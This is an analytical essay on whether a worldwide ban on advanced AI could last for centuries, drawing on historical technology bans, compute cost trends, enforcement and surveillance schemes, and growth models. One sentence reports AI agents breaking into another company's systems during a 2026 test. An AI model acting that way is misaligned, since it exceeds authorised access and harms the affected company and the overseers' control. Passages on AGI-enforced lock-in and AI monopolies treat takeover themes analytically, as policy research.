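
The biological halts ended at a rate of about 10% a year at first and 1% a year later, but the twelve nuclear power restrictions do not show this pattern. In their first six years, they were in force for a combined total of about 69 years, and only Ukraine's ended, a rate of 1.4% a year. Those that lasted longer added about 238 years to the total, and seven of them ended, a rate of about 2.9% a year. The difference is too small to show that such restrictions become easier to lift with age, and reversals attract more attention than restrictions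 that stay in place. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that the rate falls towards zero.

Four of the eight restrictions that ended did so in 2025 and 2026, when governments were reacting to the same war, the same worries about imported fuel and the same expected growth in electricity demand. An annual rate of lifting restrictions doesn't show this clustering, because it averages over quiet decades and crises. A ban that has lasted thirty quiet years may be close to repeal if a shock makes the banned technology valuable again. For the same reason, the remaining bans will not necessarily be lifted at the recent pace.

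Governments reversed restrictions faster when they felt more directly threatened and were readier to act. The United States resumed nuclear tests fourteen days after the Soviet Union did. Belgium extended the lives of two reactors within a month of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but its parliament took over three years to repeal the nuclear phase-out. Finland and the Baltic states took about as long to give notice that they would leave the landmine ban treaty. Better designs alone led to reversals much more slowly. The FAA foresaw quiet supersonic aircraft in 1973 but proposed to allow them only after a president told it to.

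## Whether a worldwide ban could be held in place for centuries

Governments that lifted restrictions often did so because of something another country did. The United States resumed nuclear tests because the Soviet Union had, and Finland left the landmine treaty because of Russia's war in Ukraine. A worldwide ban would leave no country outside it to set an example or pose a threat. Nobody has seen how long such a ban would last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, humankind has arguably never lived under one political authority. The nearest evidence comes from large states that are said to have held back a technology for centuries while people elsewhere kept using it.

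### China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire

The first Ming emperor of China banned private seafaring in 1371, and the ban stayed in law for 196 years, until 1567. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven fleets into the Indian Ocean, some of them as far as East Africa. The Ming court then stopped paying for such voyages because they were expensive, many officials opposed them and the Mongols threatened the northern border. Kevin Kelly counted this as a ban on exploration ships that lasted three centuries, but popular accounts tend to merge the end of the voyages with the earlier ban on private seafaring.

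Smugglers ignored the Ming dynasty's ban on private overseas trade for much of the time it was in force. By the 1550s they were fighting the government's coastal forces, and officials in Fujian province later persuaded the court to license private traders instead. No foreign power forced the change, though foreign buyers and silver had made smuggling profitable.

Noel Perrin told the best-known story of this kind in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa government, which had united the country, put gunmaking under central control in 1607. In Perrin's account, the Japanese then gradually went back to the sword, which he took as evidence that a society can turn away from a weapon.

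Japan's Tokugawa government registered and limited guns but never abolished them. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that villagers owned many guns, largely to drive wild animals off their crops. Gun design hardly improved for about 250 years, probably because the country was at peace for most of that time. It changed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853, and both sides in the civil war of 1868 used imported rifles.

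The Ottoman Empire may never have banned printing. According to many histories, Sultan Bayezid II outlawed it in 1485 on pain of death, and the ban held until Ibrahim Müteferrika received permission to print in Turkish in 1727, 242 years later. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz traced the story to European writers, and no copy of the decree has turned up. Even if there was a ban, Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century. Müteferrika's own press produced fewer than twenty titles in his lifetime, which suggests that weak demand had also held printing back.

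These cases are weak evidence that a strict ban can last for centuries, and only slightly better evidence that foreigners always end one. Outside force clearly brought the change only in Japan. Japan also came closest to the conditions of a worldwide ban, which would have no outsiders, because its government kept nearly all foreigners out from 1639. Progress there slowed but did not stop. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a tumour from a patient under general anaesthesia, about four decades before Western surgeons began using it.

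### Cardwell's law

The historian Donald Cardwell observed in 1972 that no nation has stayed very creative in technology for more than a historically short period. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, named this Cardwell's law and offered an explanation in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and later work. A new technology makes some people's skills and equipment worthless, so those people press the government to block it. Each successful invention also creates a new group with something to lose from the next one, and eventually one of these groups succeeds.

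Mokyr thinks Europe escaped this fate because it was politically divided. Each country's creative period ended, but another then took the lead, as the Netherlands did after northern Italy and Britain did after the Netherlands. Division also weakened resistance to inventions, because a ruler who blocked one could lose his best craftsmen to a neighbour and perhaps lose the next war.

Dividing humanity into many societies could make a worldwide halt to new technology much less likely. Suppose each society is open to new technology 10% of the time, independently of the others. A single society is then closed 90% of the time. With three societies, all are closed at once 73% of the time. That falls to 12% with twenty societies and about 0.5% with fifty. A world state would be like the single society, closed most of the time but open now and then, so Cardwell's law predicts long periods of stagnation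 under a world government rather than permanent stagnation.

Political division was not enough for progress, since India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Mokyr accepted this, and argued in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that European scholars also shared one intellectual community, so a writer whose ideas were unwelcome in one state could publish in another. Political unity does not always prevent invention either. Song China (960–1279) developed movable type and gunpowder weapons while one government ruled most Chinese people, although that government had powerful enemies to the north.

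### How the outside could disappear

A treaty could deliberately leave no country outside a ban, which is why Bostrom worries most about tightly enforced global agreements. Robin Hanson thinks many countries could adopt the same limits even without a treaty. In his 2020 essay *The World Forager Elite*, he asks why countries that compete with one another regulate so alike. If one country gives up a useful technology, the others should want it more. Yet most countries copied American rules on aircraft and radio frequencies, and China did not break with other countries on human cloning, though many people had predicted it would.

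Hanson's explanation is that prominent people around the world talk to one another, reach a shared opinion and expect the authorities to follow it. A regulator who departs from the consensus will be blamed far more for a failure than one who follows it. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree what to do. He also cites the economist John Nye's suggestion that only a few countries can pursue a new technology at first, so they set the early rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere hesitate to defy them.

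The pandemic is his main example. Health authorities had planned to treat the virus like earlier ones, then changed their minds at almost the same time. Friedman noticed the same thing in *The Virtue of Diversity*. He observes that France, Italy and Japan eat very different food but had nearly the same covid policies when nobody could be sure which policies worked. That similarity makes it less likely that every government had independently found the best answer.

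But the agreement was never complete. Sweden declined to impose a general lockdown. Hanson wrote that authorities had rejected challenge trials everywhere, but in 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the virus. China and South Korea kept building nuclear reactors during the decades when most Western countries did not. Hanson also says that policy has varied much more over time than between countries. If the same people shape opinion everywhere, it can change everywhere at once, as it seems to have done on nuclear power in 2025 and 2026. Convergence would make a worldwide ban more likely, but it is no reason to expect the ban to last for centuries.

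The odds of a worldwide ban depend on whether governments decide independently. One reader of Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* listed ten powers that would all have to agree, gave each a 20% chance of agreeing, and multiplied these to get about one in ten million. Another replied that the decisions are not independent, because every government faces the same facts about AI and has similar reasons to fear it. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance would be 20%. The same correction applies to Mokyr's argument, since fifty countries that copy three leaders protect progress little better than three countries would.

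In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel argued that a leader who never stopped talking about catastrophe could win support for a world government with the power to halt science. His political claim is that frightened people will accept a world state, and with it stagnation, in return for safety. Thiel described this as the way the Antichrist would come to power, but the claim does not depend on the theology.

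The history of nuclear weapons counts against that claim. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a campaign for world government that faded once the United States and the Soviet Union had committed themselves to the Cold War. Few people in the West revived the demand, even after the invention of hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two American thinkers known for their realism about power, were among the exceptions, concluding around 1960 that a world state had become logically necessary. Barnett recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone further between 1945 and 1948, when he favoured threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government.

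Fear of the bomb won over some eminent thinkers but neither superpower. Someone who shares Thiel's worry could answer that each superpower feared the other more than it feared the bomb. Governments might unite more readily against a technology that seemed dangerous no matter who built it, and advocates of a halt describe superintelligence this way.

If a world state did form, people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet", which is one of the main objections in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. The physicists who fled Germany in 1933 could resume their work because other countries took them in. *Singleton*, an essay on the benefits and risks of world government, accepts that one would make workable rules for AI and synthetic biology at least conceivable, but it also counts a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk.

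The physicist David Deutsch describes a halt that would need little policing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that nearly all past societies were static, meaning that people seldom saw anything important change in their lifetimes. They stayed static because they raised children to follow custom, and the children lost the ability to criticise it. Athens and Florence each had a brief period of openness, and Deutsch thinks only the period that began with the Enlightenment has lasted.

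If Deutsch is right, Heninger's objection that each generation must be persuaded afresh is weaker, because people who never learned to question a rule need little persuading. But such a society must discourage criticism of everything, which a ban on one technology does not require. Deutsch also thinks static societies are fragile, since they cannot create the knowledge needed to deal with an unfamiliar danger. A static world might therefore end in extinction rather than recovery. Barnett similarly mentions that some other disaster could kill everyone during a long enough halt.

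### The falling cost of breaking a ban

Barnett bases his case against a lasting ban on the price of computation. He starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over thirty years. He therefore expects that people will eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which he estimated in 2023 would cost around $1 million. Whoever trained such a system could then copy it cheaply, perhaps onto consumer devices.

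He next supposes that an international ban raises the price of computer hardware by 1,000%, making it eleven times as expensive. The price would return to its old level after halving about 3.5 times, which would take seven to ten years at his halving time of two to three years. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

These figures date from 2023 and have held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which halves the price of a given level of performance every 2.6 years. Barnett based his nine-month halving time for algorithms on image recognition. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range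 of five to fourteen months.

The price of 10²⁴ calculations has fallen less than these trends suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing time for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, or roughly $1.7 million per 10²⁴ calculations. Developers have trained many systems with far more than 10²⁴ calculations without reaching human-level AI, so Barnett's figure applies only to methods as efficient as the brain. If anyone found such methods, the upper limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be too high to prevent human-level AI.

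One of Barnett's readers replied that a ban would slow the progress that is supposed to defeat it. Companies improve chips quickly because they sell so many of them, and a tenfold rise in price would take away much of their incentive to do so. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay on pausing AI, goes further and says an ideal global pause would also cover building more AI hardware. The table shows how much a slowdown in chip progress matters.

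| Speed of progress during the ban | Years until an elevenfold price rise disappears |
|---|---|
| Hardware prices halve every 2–3 years, algorithms do not improve | 7–10 |
| Hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, algorithms halve the computing needed every 8 months | 1.8 |
| Both at half that speed | 3.6 |
| Both at a tenth of that speed | 18 |

Barnett expects algorithmic progress to be the harder part to stop, because he thinks small experiments and shared ideas produce most of it. To halt it, he says, governments would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this. It found that much of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the system, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. If so, a ban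 on large training runs would block a good part of the progress without censorship of papers.

Even a severe slowdown would not be enough for a ban that has to last centuries. An elevenfold price rise would stay effective for a hundred years only if the combined cost of hardware and algorithms halved no more than once every 29 years, and for three hundred years only if it halved no more than once every 87. Governments would have to nearly stop progress in computing or keep tightening the rules. If chips reach physical limits on their own while training still needs a large and visible data centre, a ban would be much easier to hold than Barnett supposes.

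### Loose or tight enforcement

If governments enforce a ban loosely, it will probably erode as the forbidden work gets cheaper, and Bostrom warns that in the meantime the work continues in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes. Stricter enforcement can make a ban last longer, but it needs an authority that permanently watches everyone who could break the ban. Barnett therefore expects a long AI pause to need a global police state, though he calls that conclusion uncertain.

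The idea of such an authority comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from a few common materials. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police can seldom prevent crimes, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and some people would act destructively if they could.

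Bostrom imagines one solution in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously send recordings to computers, which alert a human officer if the wearer seems to be doing something forbidden. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of global output. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build the system, and he discusses the danger that it could be used for tyranny.

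Barnett thinks the damage from the ban would outlast it. He notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after communist rule ended. Similarly, people who had lived for generations under a surveillance regime might remain distrustful or submissive after it lifted the ban.

Several readers thought Barnett had exaggerated the need for a totalitarian government to enforce a pause on AI. One argued that governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so a pause hardly makes totalitarianism more likely. Barnett answered that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies. Another reader imagined learning that AI in 2230 was much the same as in 2030, and guessed that the explanation would be strong norms and treaties to monitor chips and their supply chains. Such monitoring would work only if inspectors could tell dangerous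 computing from ordinary computing.

This third possibility makes the dilemma less urgent. As long as training takes thousands of advanced chips that very few companies can make, inspectors can watch factories and data centres rather than private life. They would need to watch people only once a dangerous system could be trained on home equipment. How soon that happens depends on the rates of progress in the table, so a government that wants a long ban without a police state has a strong reason to restrict hardware early.

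The incentive to cheat is also disputed. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which persist because a small country gains by undercutting the rest. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in 2025 the United States, the most powerful country, got the other G7 members to exempt its companies. A reader objected that the comparison fails if building advanced AI endangers the builder too, since no dictator wants to lose power to a superintelligence. Another added that if a country grew rich from such AI without disaster, it would have shown that the AI can be built safely, which would remove the reason for the pause. Cheating would end the ban for a good reason only if the country was right that its AI was safe.

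### When states would keep a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two rival states would each pause out of self-interest alone. In the model, each state either races or pauses. Racing is faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. After a safe win, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control harms each state by *C*.

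For two evenly matched states, a mutual pause is stable if

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) ÷ 2 − 1,

where *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology. A high value means that a small gain in speed does little to decide who wins. The table applies this formula, and a similar one for a state whose rival keeps racing, to the three settings that Roussel and colleagues use.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause whatever the other does if *C* is above |
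|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A state that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good falls within this range in all three rows, though only just in the second. A large lead makes agreement harder. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both race or both pause, then in the first setting the state that is behind agrees to pause only if *C* is above 3.6. At lower values, the leader may pause while its rival races to catch up.

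Roussel and colleagues infer from opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety summits since 2023 that governments now consider losing control of AI more harmful than they once did. They acknowledge that the scope for a moratorium still appears limited. Polls and summits are indirect evidence of what leaders would do if a decisive advantage were within reach. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

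The model also has little bearing on a ban that lasts for centuries. When both states pause in the model, they only make the race slower and safer. One of them still wins later, and that prospect is the whole reward for pausing. Under a permanent ban nobody would win, so this reason to keep it would disappear.

Each state also chooses only once, while real governments would have to choose repeatedly. Roussel and colleagues expect that over time a state would pause only until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead. If the two states together change leaders 25 times in a century, and each new leader has a 2% chance of withdrawing, the moratorium has a 60% chance of lasting a hundred years and a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand.

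### Institutions that do not drift

A world government could avoid the problem of rivals, but it would itself have to last for centuries. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that old empires were no less likely to collapse than young ones. At that constant rate, an empire has a 26% chance of lasting three hundred years and a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. Unlike those empires, however, a world state would have no foreign enemies.

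*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several things that made past institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, and rebellion from within. A world state that also froze technology would face less foreign intervention and less technological or social change. But its leaders would still die, and their successors might want something else.

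Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of human mental work, could remove this last source of change. People once passed on knowledge by word of mouth, with errors in every generation. Writing is more reliable, but it preserves little of what its author had in mind, and later readers interpret it to suit themselves. AGI could preserve an entire mind, so rulers could consult the founders centuries later. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide what the American constitution means.

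Digital records are also easy to protect. A government could keep ten copies in different places and replace any lost ones every year. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in ten billion. AI soldiers and police loyal to the preserved goals would make rebellion hopeless. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its original aims for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone will do it.

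The argument is hard to apply to a ban on advanced AI, because enforcers who obey their own ban lack the means to make it permanent. If they keep AGI for themselves, they could hold everyone else back for a very long time, but the world would then have an AI monopoly rather than a halt, and would still face the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

Existing AI could still do part of the surveillance, and the draft treaty would leave it legal. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million people. Software can now do much of the listening. At four cents per hour of recorded speech, which one commercial service charged in 2024, transcribing six hours a day costs $88 a year per person. That is below Bostrom's $140, although it leaves out the cameras and the analysis.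 If the software raised a false alarm about one person in a thousand each day and each alarm took an officer an hour to check, a million officers could check all the false alarms worldwide.

Cheap surveillance helps a government control its subjects, but its leaders can still change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited one of the largest secret police forces in history and loosened the Soviet system anyway. Current AI may also be unreliable for enforcing a ban, given that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

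If the four sources of instability contributed equally to the collapse of Arbesman's empires, a world state that had no foreign enemies and used existing AI to suppress rebellion would face half the usual yearly risk of collapse. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would rise from 1% to about 10%. To raise that chance close to certainty, it would have to stop its leaders from dying or bind their successors, and the only known proposal for doing that relies on the AI it had banned.

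## Whether stopping AI would stop progress in general

Even a thousand-year ban on AI would lead to general stagnation only if restrictions spread to most of technology, or if other fields could not keep advancing without AI.

### How far restrictions have spread

Restrictions on one technology often affect related ones. Europe's rules on GM crops came to cover gene-edited plants, and the American rider against editing embryos also blocks a treatment for mitochondrial disease. In both cases, the wording of an older rule also applied to a technique that raised somewhat different concerns.

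A restriction can also discourage researchers after it ends. In August 2010 an American court suspended federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and an appeals court let the funding resume 17 days later. Of the 370 researchers in California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 were delaying planned work on these cells and 34 were moving away from it. That is a strong reaction to a short interruption, though the lawsuit continued. But scientists who drop one subject usually take up another, so medicine as a whole probably lost less than stem cell research did.

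Nuclear power is a larger test of whether stopping one technology slows others. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) examines what followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (TMI). American spending on nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion by the late 1990s, in 2022 prices. By then, research on fission, the process that powers today's reactors, received almost nothing. Fusion had no part in the accident, yet its funding fell by 75%. The decline in fission research may have spread to fusion, but oil had become cheap in the meantime, and the government also cut research on solar power.

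Other parts of nuclear science did not shrink. The number of American doctorates in nuclear physics and nuclear engineering stayed about the same for 25 years, and patents on radiation protection nearly tripled around the time of the accident. Poberejsky and Gex found a collapse in only one class of nuclear patents, those for obtaining energy from radioactive sources, which fell from about 250 a year to about 30 in 1980. That class is narrow, since reactors and power plants have their own classes. The drop also seems too early for the accident to explain fully. Patent offices usually take more than a year to process an application, so an accident in March 1979 should not have had its full effect by 1980.

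### What the nuclear halt cost

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what the United States loses each year by making new reactors too expensive. It assumes that under different rules, nuclear plants could produce electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal plants and take over another fifth of the market. That fifth is about 800 million megawatt-hours, so the saving would be $16 billion a year, or roughly 0.06% of American economic output. If the reactors replaced gas plants instead, they would save almost nothing.

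The indirect harms are larger. Replacing coal would avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and 20,000 early deaths from air pollution, while replacing gas would avoid about $20 billion and 2,000 deaths. Poberejsky and Gex estimate 2.3 million early deaths between 1979 and 2020, or about 56,000 a year. They assume the country would have built about 200 more reactors and that reactors would have become about three times as powerful. They base the second assumption on a statistical link between patents and reactor size, so their figure is better treated as an upper limit.

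The American economy kept growing despite this. Real output per person roughly doubled between 1978 and 2023, and annual patent grants rose from about 66,000 to more than 300,000, partly because foreign inventors applied for more. Productivity growth did slow in the 1970s, and some writers blame expensive energy and heavier regulation. But it also slowed in France, which went on to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors.

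Some people see a general habit of caution behind such halts, but governments can restrict one technology while loosening limits on another. *The axis of US decline*, a newsletter essay, groups opposition to nuclear power, AI and data centres together and calls decline a choice. If one habit explained all three, governments should become stricter or looser in every field at once. In May 2025, however, the American government suspended funding for some virus research, and a month later the same president ordered an end to the ban on supersonic flight. Computing also grew with few restrictions during the decades when reactor building had almost stopped.

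### Limits on computers

A halt to AI could affect more fields than a halt to reactors because nearly every field uses computers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow groups of more than 16 advanced AI chips only in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year, governments would have to lower the limit to one chip within about two and a half years to keep restricting the same abilities. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers.

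To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would also ban research on better methods for general AI. They expect the ban to do negligible damage outside AI, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would restrict this small group's work so that they could leave everyone else's computers alone. The ban could still expand to other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

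If the research ban failed, the pressure to restrict ordinary computers would return. In *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander (2023) jokes that regulators would push people back to the machines of 1990 and then to punch cards. He expects the public to withdraw its support once a ban interferes with laptops and gaming computers. If he is right, trying to restrict all computing would more likely end the ban than stop progress.

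### A future without AI

Other fields might also stall because they need AI, even if no rule restricted them. Alexander expects a future without AI to be "short and grim". He thinks humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expects economic and technological stagnation, authoritarian and mob rule, falling birth rates and genetic decline to impoverish the world. Without AI, he gives a "50%+ chance" that within a hundred years humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela", meaning severe economic and political decline. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

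He does not usually worry about these problems, because he thinks they would take generations to become critical and expects a new technology to transform the situation first. A ban on AI would remove the most likely candidate. The only other one he knows of is genetic enhancement, which he considers "even more bannable". He still thinks short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of decline, and he does not conclude that companies should hurry.

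Jeffrey Heninger replied in his essay for AI Impacts that these problems are real, but that the chance of them leading to death or dystopia is nowhere near 50%. He cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from biology this century. He adds that building AI to protect against synthetic biology makes no sense if AI is the more dangerous of the two. He expects the typical person to be much richer in a hundred years without advanced AI. To him, political trends look bad over the past decade but wonderful over the past century.

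Alexander's two percentages are not enough to determine which course is safer, because AI would leave some of the other dangers in place. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of ruining the world and everything else has a 50% chance. Building AI then lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk from everything else by more than a quarter. If that other risk is below 20%, building AI raises the total even if it eliminates the other risk entirely. This comparison treats extinction and decline as equally bad, which makes Alexander's case look stronger than it is.

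After the essay appeared, Matthew Barnett wrote to Alexander that it made little sense to take worldwide decline seriously while dismissing a lasting worldwide ban. Alexander answered that the two might combine. Regulation could slow progress in chips and algorithms so much that nobody can train a dangerous system on a laptop before "civilization loses its ability to do technological advance entirely". This would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than a global police state. The ban would then have to last only until decline made it unnecessary, rather than for centuries.

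Heninger's reply is weakest on birth rates, which he addresses only with a phrase about hope in future generations. Economists have also worked out this part of Alexander's forecast more precisely than any other.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population constant without immigration. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to technology if the whole world follows. In his model, new ideas come from people, and ideas are the only source of rising income per person. The growth rate of technology is

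*α* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

*N* is the population, and *A* is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas. The constant *α* measures how inventive people are. If *λ* is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much growth, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If *β* is 3, once technology has doubled, the same number of people produce only one-eighth as much growth. Jones takes this value from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that many industries need ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of improvement.

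If technology first grows at a rate *g* and the population shrinks at a rate *η*, technology approaches a ceiling of

*A*₀ × (1 + *βg* ÷ (*λη*))^(1/*β*),

where *A*₀ is today's level. With growth of 1% a year, a population that falls by 0.5% a year, *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3, the ceiling is (1 + 3 × 0.01 ÷ 0.005)^(1/3). That is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's level.

The reason for the ceiling is that a shrinking population has only so many years of work left in it. At 0.5% a year, everyone who will ever live from now on adds up to 200 years of a population the size of today's. Technology therefore ends where a constant population would have brought it in 200 years. It covers half the distance in about 86 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years for two versions of the model. Those figures match a decline of 0.5% a year, although the text around them uses 1%.)

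The table gives the level of technology relative to today's. The three rows with AI assume that the population falls by 0.5% a year and that AI never improves.

| Assumption | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls 0.5% a year, no help from AI | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| AI doubles what each person contributes | 1.79 | 2.29 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
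| AI independently does a tenth as much research as people do today | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.15 | None |
| AI independently does as much research as people do today | 1.85 | 2.78 | 3.33 | None |
| Population stays constant, no help from AI | 1.59 | 2.52 | 3.14 | None |

If the population stabilises, progress slows greatly but never stops. Growth falls from 1% a year to 0.25% after a century and to 0.03% after a thousand years. During the first century, growth is almost as fast with a shrinking population as with a constant one, because most of the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. In this model, a pause of twenty or thirty years would therefore do little to bring general stagnation closer.

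An AI system that only makes people more productive raises the ceiling without removing it, because its contribution shrinks as the number of people using it falls. Once AI can do even a small amount of research independently, there is no ceiling. If companies could also increase the number of these machine researchers by 3% a year, technology would eventually grow by 1% a year for as long as they kept building them, even if AI became no more capable.

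Jones says that his results are "not a forecast", and he names AI among the things that could keep living standards rising. The ceiling also depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find. If they did not get harder to find, technology in the example would end at 7.4 times today's level. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) uses a related model that includes machines and buildings. In that model, productivity and output can outpace a shrinking population if research is productive enough, which is a condition of the model rather than a measured result.

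The world's population has also not begun to decline. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) mentions a projected population of 10.3 billion in 2084 and discusses several possibilities after that, including a decline followed by recovery. If the population grows until 2084 and then falls by 0.5% a year, the ceiling in the example rises only from 1.9 to about 2.2.

Jones also finds that a government can wait too long to encourage larger families. In his calibration, a society can no longer escape stagnation if this policy begins after technological growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year. By then, ideas are so hard to find that additional inventors would not contribute enough to justify raising them, and even the best policy leads to a shrinking population. An AI system that did research independently could still restart growth at that stage, if people knew how to build it and were allowed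 to.

### What existing AI adds to research

The effect of a halt at today's level therefore depends on whether existing AI only assists researchers or can replace some of them. Most measurements concern assistance. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2026) tracked about 169,000 authors who posted papers online between January 2022 and July 2024. It used a detector to find signs of large language models (AI systems that generate text) and compared each author's output before and after their first flagged paper. Relative to other authors, those who adopted the models posted 36% more papers on a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The increase was 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences.

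At the latter two sites, the increase reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English, which makes it easier to publish ideas but not to come up with them.

Some of the increase may come from how adopters are identified. When a researcher starts writing more papers for any reason, the detector has more chances to flag her as an adopter. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that critics simulated this process and found similar increases even when LLMs had no effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this kind of selection and defends the link, but an association would not prove that LLMs caused the increase.

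Suppose the increase is entirely real and each additional paper is worth as much as the others. If everyone who contributes ideas became 36% to 60% more productive, the ceiling on technology in Jones's model would rise from 1.9 times today's level to between 2.1 and 2.2 times. Assistance on this scale would be valuable for decades but would make little difference to the level technology eventually reaches.

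AI might also lead researchers towards the same few questions. A study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of subjects that science covers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a way this could slow progress. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas, and combinations of distant ideas add the most knowledge. Automation speeds up growth at first, but it also leads inventors to combine more closely related ideas, and beyond a certain point more automation slows growth. This result comes from a simulation, so nobody knows whether real research is near that point.

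*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on scientific writing, which is an indirect sign of discovery. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in July 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. A halt that began now would leave researchers with the systems of late 2026, so these studies probably understate how much AI could still help them.

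### A frontier cap and a full ban

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a frontier cap, which would stop the training of more powerful general systems but let people keep using existing ones. A full ban would take those away too, along with specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ calculations. That is less than a third of the amount at which the draft would require approval, so biologists could train a similar system without permission.

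A cap would still affect some science. The company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations to train ESM3, a large model that designs proteins, which is just over the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe, specialised AI, but officials would have to decide whether a system that designs proteins is safe. Broad exceptions would protect more research, but would also give companies a way to develop general systems by calling them specialised.

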